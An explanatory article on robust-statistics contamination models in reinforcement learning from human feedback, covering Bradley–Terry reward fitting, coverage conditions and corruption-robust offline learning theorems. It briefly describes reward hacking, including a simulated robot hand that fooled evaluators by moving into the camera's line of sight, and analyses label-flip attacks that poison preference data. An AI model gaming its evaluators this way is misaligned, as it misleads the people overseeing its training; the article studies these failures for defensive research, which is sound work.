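# Contamination models from robust statistics in reinforcement learning from human feedback

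## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Its best-known use is turning language models, which continue a piece of text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. People sometimes judge wrongly because they misread, get tired or are swayed by a confident tone, and some may occasionally lie. Robust statistics studies how much one can still learn when part of the data is wrong in an arbitrary way. A contamination model is a precise assumption about how much of the data may be corrupt and how. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) applied such a model to RLHF and gave what they believed to be the first proofs that a learner can get close to the best behaviour from a fixed set of partly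 corrupted comparisons. Related theorems deal with hostile annotators and with false rewards during training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every behaviour a number, and a program adjusts itself by trial and error to earn more. It is hard to write such a rule for a task like summarising an article fairly, and a slightly wrong rule can lead to reward hacking, where the program finds behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's comparisons of behaviours. Comparisons take less effort than marks out of ten, which vary between annotators. Developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)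 for the model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers.

### From comparisons to a score

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *evaluator* judges the responses. In the basic procedure the evaluator is a person, but it can also be an automatic checker or another model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with a language model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original poster, and asked paid labellers which of two was better. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

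To turn "this one is better" into a number, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the reward difference is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. A difference of zero means an even split, and doubling the difference to 1.69 raises the preference to about 84%. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of zero.

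In the 70% case, three answers in ten favour the response with the lower reward. These answers are not mistakes under Bradley–Terry, which already allows for ordinary disagreement and wavering. In the robustness literature, corruption means data that does not follow the formula at all. The formula also excludes circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number. Write r̂ for its score, to keep it apart from the true reward r. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

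−log σ(r̂(x, preferred response) − r̂(x, rejected response))

If the model scores y₁ 0.85 higher than y₂, the loss is 0.36 for each answer that agrees with this ranking and 1.20 for each that disagrees. When 70% of answers favour y₁, the average loss is 0.61, the lowest that any score difference can give, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores the two equally. The fit therefore recovers the true difference if there are enough comparisons of the same two responses. In practice few pairs recur, so the model has to generalise from one pair to another.

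People cannot judge every response that a policy produces during training, so a reward model has to generalise from the responses they do judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The researchers hired 40 contractors and fitted the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using only the reward model to score its responses.

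### From the score to a policy

The policy now produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this goes wrong. Language models trained on a learned reward without any restraint often end up writing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note. The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from a reference policy μ, normally the model as it stood before this stage. In the notation of *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), the policy π should maximise the average, over its own responses, of

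r̂(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / μ(y|x))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from μ, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from.

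The best policy for this objective has π(y|x) proportional to μ(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 0.85, the trained policy favours the higher-scoring one by 7 to 3 at β = 1, the same odds as in the human judgments, and by about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference into near certainty, which is desirable when the score is right.

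The reward model is often accurate enough for training. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

### Fixed data and fresh data

In *offline* learning, the comparisons form a fixed dataset and the learner cannot collect more. In *online* learning, people judge responses from the policy as it changes, and their judgments are used in the next round of training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction. Real projects have combined elements of both. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, retraining on all the data so far before each new batch, and called this arrangement offline. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the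 cycle, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" for any method that samples from the current policy during training, even if a frozen reward model does all the scoring. But a method with a frozen reward model is offline by the definition above, because no person judges anything new after the dataset is complete.

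Robustness theorems treat finished datasets and online learning separately because errors affect them differently. A finished dataset already contains its bad judgments, so one can specify what share of the judgments is corrupt. In online learning, people's judgments are used to update the policy, which then generates the next responses they see, so an error can change which responses are judged at all.

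The two settings also use different measures of performance. Offline theorems bound the *suboptimality gap*, which is how much less true reward the learned policy earns, on average, than some target policy, usually the best one. If the target averages 2.0 and the learned policy 1.7, the gap is 0.3. Because the gap is measured in the true reward r, a policy can score well on r̂ and still have a large gap. Online theorems bound *regret*, the same shortfall added up over all rounds, including the early ones, when the learner has little data.

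*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) collects results for clean data. In one of them, the offline gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n comparisons, so four times the data halves it. Later work improved this to roughly 1/n when the performance measure includes the KL penalty. Online regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T, in which case the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on that average is a tenth of what it was after 100. When the data is corrupted, collecting more of the same is no longer guaranteed to close the gap.

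### Coverage

These offline results require *coverage*, meaning that the data must contain enough of the responses that matter. Song and colleagues measure coverage by dividing each response's probability under the policy of interest by its probability under the policy that generated the data, then taking the largest ratio. If that maximum is C, an error that affects some share of the responses in the data can affect at most C times that share of the policy's output. For example, a response that makes up 0.1% of the data and 20% of the trained policy's output has a ratio of 200, so misjudging it is hard to notice in the dataset but affects a fifth of what users receive.

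Theorems differ in how much coverage they assume. The strictest condition is that the data cover every policy that could be learned. A milder one, which *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) adopts from earlier work, requires coverage only of the target policy. Song and colleagues show that the coverage needed also depends on the algorithm. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is guaranteed to reach the best policy only under the strictest condition. The two-stage procedure needs coverage only of policies near the reference, because its KL penalty keeps the learned policy close to the reference.

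The KL penalty does not ensure coverage, because the divergence is an average and coverage concerns the worst case. A policy with a KL divergence below 1 can give, a tenth of the time, a response that the reference policy would give about once in 220,000 tries. Song and colleagues therefore assume, rather than derive from the penalty, that the ratio stays reasonably small near the reference policy.

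### A wrong judgment and a wrong generalisation

A trained policy's bad responses can score well for two reasons, which people often conflate when they discuss reward hacking.

In *evaluator error*, the person judges wrongly and the dataset records the mistake. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another experiment they cite, people watching a simulated robot hand on a flat screen could not tell whether it was reaching for an object or only moving into the line of sight, and the robot learned to move into the line of sight. Stiennon and colleagues report that in earlier work on summaries, labellers applied a different notion of quality from the one the researchers had in mind, so the labellers liked the resulting model's summaries but the researchers were disappointed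 by them.

Such mistakes carry through to the trained policy even when the fitting and the optimisation work as designed. Casper and colleagues imagine two kinds of action. Evaluators always recognise that A is worth 1. They recognise B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. B is the better choice on average, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly scores B 0.41 below A. With β = 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to choose either action before training then chooses A about 58 times as often as B.

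*Reward-model error* occurs when the reward model learns the wrong reward function from correct judgments. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons but score other responses differently. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length even though every label is correct. Casper and colleagues point out that even unlimited training data may not be enough to identify the correct function. The policy increases the error by moving towards unfamiliar responses, where the reward model is least reliable.

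Developers address reward-model error by collecting new human judgments of the policy's current responses, since correct labels for those responses make the reward model's scores more accurate. This may not help at all with evaluator error, because the same people will tend to make the same mistake when they judge the same kind of response. The two errors are also hard to tell apart. Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results, so a mistake people made when labelling is likely to recur in the test.

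Agreement rates also do not measure how much evaluator error there is. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Some of the disagreement is the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model allows for, and people who share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer. Calling a judgment wrong requires assuming a true reward to compare it with, as the theorems do.

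What follows is mainly about evaluator error. The simplest theorems assume an upper bound on the contamination fraction ε, the share of data that is corrupted. Policy-dependent error is much harder to handle. It can become more common because training steers the policy towards responses that people misjudge. In both cases, the question is when the trained policy stays good even though some of the judgments are wrong.

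## What it means for a fraction of the data to be contaminated

The contamination fraction ε comes from a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. Statisticians usually assumed that their measurements followed a normal distribution exactly. Huber assumed that most of them did and that the rest could be anything:

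P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ

Each data point comes from a clean distribution P₀ with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution Q with probability ε. The learner wants to know about P₀ but isn't told which points came from it. Q can be any distribution, so a guarantee under this model has to hold for every possible Q. In preference data, a point consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response, so Q can contain strange prompts as well as wrong labels.

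### Means, medians and two measures of robustness

Suppose five people rate a response out of ten and give it 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The mean is 6.4, and the median, the middle value, is 6. If someone types the 8 as 800, the mean becomes 164.8 and the median is still 6. A single wrong entry can make the mean arbitrarily large because the mean adds up all the values. The median is just the middle value when the scores are put in order, so changing one of the original scores can't move it outside the range from 6 to 7.

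The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make its error arbitrarily large. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. In the example, changing two marks leaves the median between 5 and 8, but changing three can put it anywhere. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* warns that the breakdown point does not measure how large the error is when less of the data is corrupted. In preference data, that error can change which response wins. If 70% of answers favour response y₁, an attacker has to replace 30% of the answers to make them unanimous, which makes the fitted Bradley–Terry reward difference infinite. Replacing just over 20% is enough to make the worse response win.

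The *influence function* measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the clean distribution is replaced with copies of a single value, divided by that share. *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) discusses it as a basic tool, under the name "influence curve". A value's influence on the mean is its distance from the mean, which has no limit, while its influence on the median is bounded. For a Bradley–Terry reward difference, when a share p of clean answers favours y₁, the influence of an answer for y₂ is −1/(1 − p). Wrong answers therefore distort the inferred reward most where people nearly all agree. At p = 0.7, the influence is −3.3, so 1% of such answers lowers the inferred difference by about 0.03. At p = 0.99, the same 1% lowers it from 4.6 to 3.9.

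### What the adversary sees and when it acts

Robustness theorems must hold for the worst errors that a contamination model allows. Statisticians usually describe these errors as an adversary's choices, but the theorems also apply when there is no adversary. In *Lecture 15*, a set of notes from an MIT course, Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out that the same guarantees hold when a statistician's assumptions are slightly wrong. If the real data come from a distribution close enough to the assumed one, an adversary could have produced them by altering a few clean points. By the same reasoning, the guarantees cover honest labellers who share a blind spot, provided that their mistakes affect no more than a fraction ε of the data.

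The models differ in how much the adversary knows and what it may change. We can illustrate the differences with a large number of comparisons of the same two responses, where the true preference for y₁ is 70%, the reward difference is 0.85, and ε = 0.1.

*Random label flips* reverse each answer by chance with probability ε, regardless of the prompt and the responses, and involve no adversary. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) explains that a true preference p then appears as (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is 66% in the example. Anyone who knows ε can recover the original 70% by subtracting ε = 0.1 and dividing by 1 − 2ε = 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of Direct Preference Optimization that builds the same correction into the training loss, and puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The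 correction fails only at ε = 0.5, where the answers are coin tosses. When ε is below 0.5, random flips shrink a majority without reversing it.

This model is optimistic because it requires someone to understand the errors well enough to describe them with a single number. *DeDPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a case where that is implausible because other models supply the preference labels and their mistakes follow clear patterns.

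In *Huber contamination*, the adversary may know the clean distribution and the learner's method, but it must choose Q before the sample is drawn. It can add bad data but cannot choose which good data to remove (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). In the example, 90% of the answers are clean and 70% of those favour y₁, so clean answers for y₁ make up 63% of the total. The remaining 10% can all oppose y₁ or all support it, so the observed share for y₁ can lie anywhere from 63% to 73%, and the inferred reward difference from 0.53 to 0.99. If the true preference for y₁ is below 55.6%, clean answers for y₁ make up less than half of the total, and the adversary can make y₂ look better.

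Contamination in *total variation* also allows deletion. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The adversary may choose any distribution within distance ε of the clean one, again before sampling. It is stronger than Huber's adversary because it can choose to remove only answers for y₁. When Huber's adversary adds answers for y₂, about 30% of the answers they displace would have favoured y₂ anyway.

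In *strong contamination*, the adversary inspects the complete clean dataset and then replaces up to a fraction ε of the points with any others it chooses.

| Model | What the adversary sees | When it acts | Observed share for y₁ | Inferred reward difference | True majorities it can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No adversary | – | 66% | 0.66 | None |
| Huber | Clean distribution | Before sampling | 63–73% | 0.53–0.99 | Below 55.6% |
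| Total variation | Clean distribution | Before sampling | 60–80% | 0.41–1.39 | Below 60% |
| Strong | Every clean data point | After sampling | 60–80% | 0.41–1.39 | Below 60% |

With so many answers about one pair, an attacker gains almost nothing by seeing the data first. Seeing it can matter more in a dataset of many different comparisons, where some affect the result more than others. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who may reverse up to K answers but may not change the prompts or responses. For the simple class of policies the paper analyses, reversing an answer shifts the training gradient in proportion to how much the two responses differ in the features the policy uses. An attacker can use all K reversals on the pairs with the largest effect, whereas random flips fall mostly on ordinary pairs.

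In theory, collecting more data can offset most of the advantage an adversary gains by seeing the data before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that gathering a larger dataset and running a method on a random subset of it protects any method that already withstands an adversary who commits in advance. This works because the attacker cannot tell which points the learner will use. Their bound on the size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the original size, so a method that needs 1,000 points could need on the order of a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks, such as estimating how many different values a distribution can produce.

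Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found much smaller differences between contamination models for the narrower problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to a constant factor in the amount of data needed, an adversary gains no more from seeing the data before corrupting it than from a very slight increase in ε, and total variation contamination at ε is no harder than Huber contamination at 2ε.

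### A limit on the total, with no limit on where it falls

The ranges in the table apply when 10% of the answers *about this pair* are corrupt. The models limit only the share of the whole dataset that is corrupt, which is a much weaker assumption.

Suppose that medical questions make up 2% of the clean data and ε is 0.1 overall. Huber's adversary can choose a Q made up entirely of medical questions with wrong answers. Medical questions then make up 11.8% of what the learner sees, and about 85% of the answers to them are corrupt. An adversary that can change answers but not questions, a case that Blanc and Valiant call agnostic noise, cannot add medical questions. It can still reverse the answer to every existing one using only a fifth of its allowance.

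Even when ε is small, training can fail completely on any subject that makes up less than a fraction ε of the data. This can happen without an adversary. If labellers consistently approve one rare kind of bad response, all the data about that kind of response is wrong, even if the dataset as a whole is almost clean.

### Why more data does not remove the error

With clean data, the typical sampling error in a 70% share is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about 0.05 points after a million. Contamination adds an error that does not shrink with more comparisons. Diakonikolas and Kane note that no estimator can eliminate this error under strong contamination, because two different true distributions can produce identical data.

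When ε = 0.1, two populations with opposite majority preferences can produce the same observed share. If 55.6% of people prefer y₁ and every corrupt answer favours y₂, the observed share for y₁ is 0.9 × 55.6% = 50%. If only 44.4% prefer y₁ and every corrupt answer favours y₁, the observed share is 0.9 × 44.4% + 10%, which is also 50%. Collecting more answers would therefore not reveal which response most people prefer.

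According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a learner under Huber contamination cannot reliably tell two clean distributions apart if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 11.1 percentage points when ε = 0.1. Under total variation contamination, the limit is 2ε, or 20 points. With enough data, the learner can distinguish any two distributions that are further apart than the limit.

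One can turn this into a lower bound on the suboptimality gap. In the first population, y₁ is better by a reward of 0.22, and in the second it is worse by 0.22. A policy that always gives y₁ is optimal for the first and loses 0.22 in the second. A policy that gives each response half the time loses 0.11 in both. No policy can guarantee less than that, because whatever it gains in one population it loses in the other. For a general ε, the same calculation gives a minimum loss of

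½ · ln(1/(1 − 2ε))

For small ε, this is almost exactly ε (0.0101 at 1% contamination). It grows without limit as ε approaches one half, where corrupt answers can hide any true preference. Learners then have to accept a weaker guarantee. Bahng and Zhang describe methods that tolerate a corrupt majority by returning a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A single data point known to be clean can be enough to choose from the list.

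When the contaminated fraction is below one half, the learner can often still rank the two responses correctly. If 70% of the observed answers favor y₁ and at most 10% of answers are corrupt in Huber's sense, the true preference rate for y₁ must lie between 66.7% and 77.8%. y₁ is therefore certainly better, although the size of the reward difference is uncertain. With unlimited data and the same 10% bound, any observed share above 55% is enough to show that y₁ is better.

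The remaining error depends on what one can assume about the clean data, and it can be larger than ε. For normally distributed data, the error in the mean is of order ε, but if one knows only that the variance is bounded, it is of order √ε. For example, suppose a quantity equals 10 in 1% of cases and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.1. An adversary allowed to replace 1% of the data can turn every 10 into a zero. The learner cannot tell that the tens existed, so its estimate is off by 0.1, which is ten times ε.

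Reward models are also harder to estimate robustly because they have many parameters. Taking a separate median for each of d coordinates can leave a total error of order ε√d, so the error with 10,000 coordinates may be a hundred times larger than with one. The Tukey median, which considers the data from every direction, keeps the error at order ε for normal data but is impractical to compute when d is large. It has a breakdown point of only one third, compared with one half for the coordinate-by-coordinate median, so ranking the two by breakdown point would favor the less accurate one. Diakonikolas and Kane survey the first methods that are both accurate and fast. One of these, the filter, searches for a direction in which the data are more spread out than clean data should be, removes the points furthest out along it, and repeats.

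Many of these methods need a value for ε, which may be impossible to determine from the data. Clean answers produce a 70% share when the true preference is 70%, but 10% contamination can produce the same share when the true preference is 66.7%. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions for which a standard robust test does no better than ignoring the data when ε is set only slightly too low. Setting ε slightly too high is safer, but in some cases it greatly increases the number of samples required.

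### One name for two assumptions

Mandal and colleagues describe their assumption as the standard Huber contamination model, but their formal definition is of strong contamination, in which an attacker inspects the dataset of N comparisons and then modifies up to εN of them, changing the responses, the answers or both. The same five researchers adopt this assumption in a later paper on several agents learning together, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026). They cite the earlier paper for it but call it a "strong-contamination model". Bahng and Zhang also give "Huber contamination" as another name for strong contamination, and then list Huber's original mixture separately as the weakest of the models they compare.

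The mislabelling makes Mandal and colleagues' result sound weaker than it is. A guarantee against strong contamination also holds under Huber's original model if the dataset is large and ε is slightly smaller. ε must be smaller because the number of corrupt points in Huber's model is random. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.1, it averages 100 but exceeds 100 nearly half the time. However, a method proved safe only against Huber's original adversary may fail, on the same amount of data, against an adversary who reads the dataset before corrupting it.

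## Learning a policy from a fixed set of corrupted comparisons

Mandal and colleagues give three methods for learning a policy from a fixed dataset of N comparisons under strong contamination. The learner receives the corrupted dataset and a value for ε.

Each comparison is between two *trajectories*, which are sequences of H decisions, where H is called the horizon. A chatbot's response can count as a single decision (H = 1) or as one decision per word. The methods depend on the strong simplifying assumption that a known function describes each decision by d numbers, called its features, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning the reward then means finding the weights, θ. If x is the first trajectory's features minus the second's, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first is σ(θ·x), so fitting a reward model becomes ordinary logistic regression.

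### Dropping the comparisons that fit worst

The usual fit chooses the θ that makes all N answers as probable as possible. *Trimmed maximum likelihood* chooses θ together with a subset S containing a share 1 − ε of the comparisons, so as to maximise

Σ log σ(oₙ θ·xₙ), summed over the comparisons n in S

Here oₙ is +1 if the labeller preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. There are too many subsets to try, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons whose answers are most probable under the current θ, then refits θ to them. Neither step can make the fit worse. The algorithm stops when a round improves the fit by less than ε², which takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. It may not find the best possible θ and S, but the proof only requires a θ from which a small move towards the true weights would barely improve the fit.

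In the earlier example with a single pair of responses, the true preference for y₁ is 70%, the reward difference is 0.85 and ε is 0.1. If every corrupt answer favours y₂, the observed split is 63 to 37. Trimming removes ten answers in every hundred, all of them for y₂, and the remaining split of 63 to 27 restores the true preference of 70%. If no answers are corrupt, trimming removes ten genuine answers for y₂ and leaves 70 to 20, which inflates the reward difference to 1.25. The algorithm cannot distinguish corrupt answers from unpopular ones, and it keeps wrong answers that most labellers share because those answers fit well.

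Trimming alone is enough only if the attacker changes the answers but not the trajectories. In logistic regression, a comparison's influence on θ grows with the size of x, so an attacker who can rewrite trajectories can make a few comparisons very influential. Mandal and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts. They use the first to robustly estimate how much x varies in each direction. They rescale the second so that x varies about equally in all directions, remove suspicious points with a filter of the kind described earlier, and then trim. They use the third to learn the policy.

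### Guarding against the worst plausible reward

When the data cover every direction well, the fitted weights are close to the true ones. The algorithm then passes them to a corruption-robust offline learner, which finds a good policy for a given reward even though some of the recorded trajectories are false. Mandal and colleagues use an existing learner, R-LSVI, which has to work out from the records what each decision leads to. This is hard for a robot but trivial for a language model, because the next state is just the text so far plus one more word.

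With weaker coverage, the fitted weights can be badly wrong in directions where the data contain little information. The algorithm then builds a *confidence set* containing every θ that explains the data almost as well as the fitted one. A θ belongs to the set if its average log-likelihood per comparison is lower by no more than

6εH√d + (2d/N) · ln(HN/q)

where q is the chance that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

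For each policy, the learner then finds the θ in the set that gives the policy its smallest advantage over a reference policy, and it chooses the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. It needs a reference because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. This approach is called *pessimism* in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose that, across the set, response A's advantage over the reference ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, while B's ranges from −1 to 2. The pessimistic policy gives A, although B might be much better.

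Because the true θ is very probably in the set, the chosen policy's real advantage is at least its worst-case advantage. Its shortfall against a target policy is then no larger than the uncertainty about the target's advantage, so the data need only cover the target. Poorly covered alternatives have low worst-case advantages, so the learner avoids them.

The confidence set can be very wide, however. With H = 1, d = 100 and ε = 1%, the first term of its width is 0.6. A reward function that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, so it belongs to the set unless the fitted model's loss is below 0.09. To reach a loss that low, a model that was equally sure of every answer would have to be right about 98% of the time, far more often than labellers and researchers agreed in the Reddit project. Once the set contains the all-equal reward, no policy has a positive worst-case advantage,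 so keeping the reference policy is an optimal choice. One could use a narrower set in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

### Three guarantees and the coverage they need

Each guarantee bounds the suboptimality gap, given enough data. The conditions below are versions, in terms of features, of the coverage ratio introduced earlier.

| Coverage condition | Growth with ε | Value at ε = 1% | Main other factors |
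|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage, ξ | Nearly linear | 0.01 | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ and an exponential term |
| Bounded relative condition number, α | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | α^(1/4) · H^(5/4) · d^(3/4) |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio, ν | √ε | 0.1 | ν · H² · d^(3/2) |

*Uniform coverage* requires the compared trajectories to differ in every direction of feature space. The average squared difference along any direction must be at least ξL, where L is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature list. The number ξ therefore measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least, even if no sensible policy would go in that direction.

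The *relative condition number* α concerns only the target policy. It is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the average squared difference between the target's trajectories and the data's to the average squared difference within the data. For example, if a feature that marks one type of response appears in 0.1% of the data and 20% of the target's output, the ratio in that direction is about 100.

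The *generalised coverage ratio* ν must satisfy aᵀΣ⁻²a < ν, where a is the target's average features and Σ is a matrix that measures how much the data vary in each direction. This condition does not depend on how the target's responses vary around their average, but the required ν rises more steeply as coverage gets thinner, and in the same example it is about 10,000. Mandal and colleagues note that neither of the two conditions implies the other.

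All three guarantees need two coverage conditions. One applies to the differences between compared trajectories, because preferences provide information about reward only through these differences. The other applies to the trajectories themselves, which the robust learner uses to estimate the outcomes of decisions. The third guarantee requires a bounded α for the differences and a bounded ν for the trajectories.

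The exponents come from different steps of the methods. Near the best fit, log-likelihood falls with the square of the error in θ, so a confidence set whose width is proportional to ε allows errors of order √ε. The ε^(1/4) comes from the search for the worst reward. R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but the search also requires the rate at which that value changes with θ. The algorithm estimates this rate by changing θ at random and running R-LSVI again. The value estimates are off by about √ε, and estimating the rate from them increases the error to order ε^(1/4). This also takes on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs, which is a hundred billion, ignoring constants, for one decision, ten features and 1% contamination.

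To recover the √ε rate, Mandal and colleagues designed a robust learner that also returns its policy's average features. These averages are the slope, so the number of runs grows only as 1/ε.

The √ε bound has the better exponent, but it is larger than the ε^(1/4) bound unless ε is very small. With d = 100 and H, α, ν and all hidden constants set to 1, the √ε bound is smaller only when ε is below about one in a million. At ε = 1%, the √ε bound is 100, while the full ε^(1/4) bound, which also has a smaller term in √ε, is 20. Rewards in this model cannot differ by more than 20, so neither bound gives a useful guarantee at that level of corruption.

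### What the nearly linear bound requires

Theorem 3.3 in the paper by Mandal and colleagues covers the case of uniform coverage. It requires ξ ≥ 5ε and at least on the order of H^(3/2)(d + ln(1/q))/ε² comparisons. With probability 1 − q, the gap is then at most

f(ε) + 2√(Hd) · C₁ · (ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √ln(1/(2qε)))

Here f(ε) is the error of the robust offline learner and C₁ is a constant whose value the theorem does not give.

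The condition ξ ≥ 5ε ensures that the clean data in the weakest direction outweigh whatever the attacker can remove or hide there. In the proof, the fit's sensitivity to an error in that direction is proportional to ξ/4 − ε, which is positive when ξ exceeds 4ε, so requiring 5ε leaves a margin. At ξ = 5ε, the factor ε/ξ is 0.2 however small ε is, so lower contamination does not help if coverage falls in proportion. The proof also uses ξ ≥ ε · ln(1/ε), which is stricter than 5ε once ε is below about 0.7%. Its last line contains a term of order ε/ξ² that the theorem omits.

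Uniform coverage also becomes harder to achieve as the number of features grows. With H = 1, feature lists have a length of at most 1, so two of them differ by at most 2. The average squared differences over d perpendicular directions therefore add up to at most 4, and ξ can be no larger than 4/d. Combined with ξ ≥ 5ε, this gives

ε ≤ 0.8/d

The theorem applies at 1% contamination only if there are at most 80 features. With 4,000 features, roughly the number in the last layer of a small language model, ε must be below 0.02%. The theorem also requires a lot of data. If the hidden constant in the data requirement were 1, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset would be enough for only three features at ε = 1% and q = 5%.

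The exponential term has two parts. The part containing ε makes the bound only nearly linear. It grows slowly as ε falls, so cutting contamination from 1% to 0.01% reduces the bound by a factor of about 40 rather than 100. The other part, exp(2L), reflects how hard it is to infer the size of a large reward difference from people's answers, since nearly everyone prefers the better response. In this model L is √H, so exp(2L) is 7.4 for a single decision, about 560 for ten and 485 million for a hundred.

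For one decision, with ε = 1% and q = 5%, the exponential term is about 100. At the edge of the coverage condition, where ε/ξ is 0.2, the bound is 20C₁ times the largest possible gap, so it is informative only if C₁ is below 0.05. The theorem still establishes how the error scales, but it does not show that a reward model trained on data with 1% bad labels is safe to optimise.

There is also little experimental evidence for these methods. In their conclusion, Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world with a linear reward, and leave fine-tuning language models to future work. Extending these methods to neural networks is hard because the search for the worst reward relies on the best achievable value being a convex function of θ, which ensures that moving downhill always leads to the minimum. Convexity can fail when the reward is not linear in its parameters.

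### Several agents learning together

Nika and colleagues extend the results to n agents that act in the same environment and may have different preferences. Each comparison now has n answers, one for each agent's preferences. No single policy is best for all agents, so the goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The suboptimality gap is replaced by the *Nash gap*, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. It is zero at an equilibrium.

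Under uniform coverage, the Nash gap again scales nearly linearly with ε, with an additional factor of n. The theorem still requires ξ ≥ 5ε for the reward data, and its exponential factor grows as exp(H).

In a game with several agents, the data must cover both the target equilibrium and every *unilateral deviation* from it, in which one agent does something else while the others keep to the equilibrium. Covering only the target is enough for a single agent, because a pessimistic learner can avoid actions it knows nothing about, but in a game another agent might take them. If a dataset contains only two drivers obeying the signal at a junction, a learner can estimate from the data how well obeying works, but not whether one driver would gain by running the red light while the other waits. It therefore can't tell whether obeying is an equilibrium. Nika and colleagues cite earlier proofs that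 this coverage condition is necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in such games.

With unilateral coverage, the Nash gap grows as n√ε. The learner that achieved √ε for one agent has no known equivalent for games, so Nika and colleagues approximate the slope by the difference between robust estimates of the average features of the two policies that produced the data. It is not known whether √ε is the best possible rate under weak coverage, because the known lower bounds are linear in ε and assume uniform coverage.

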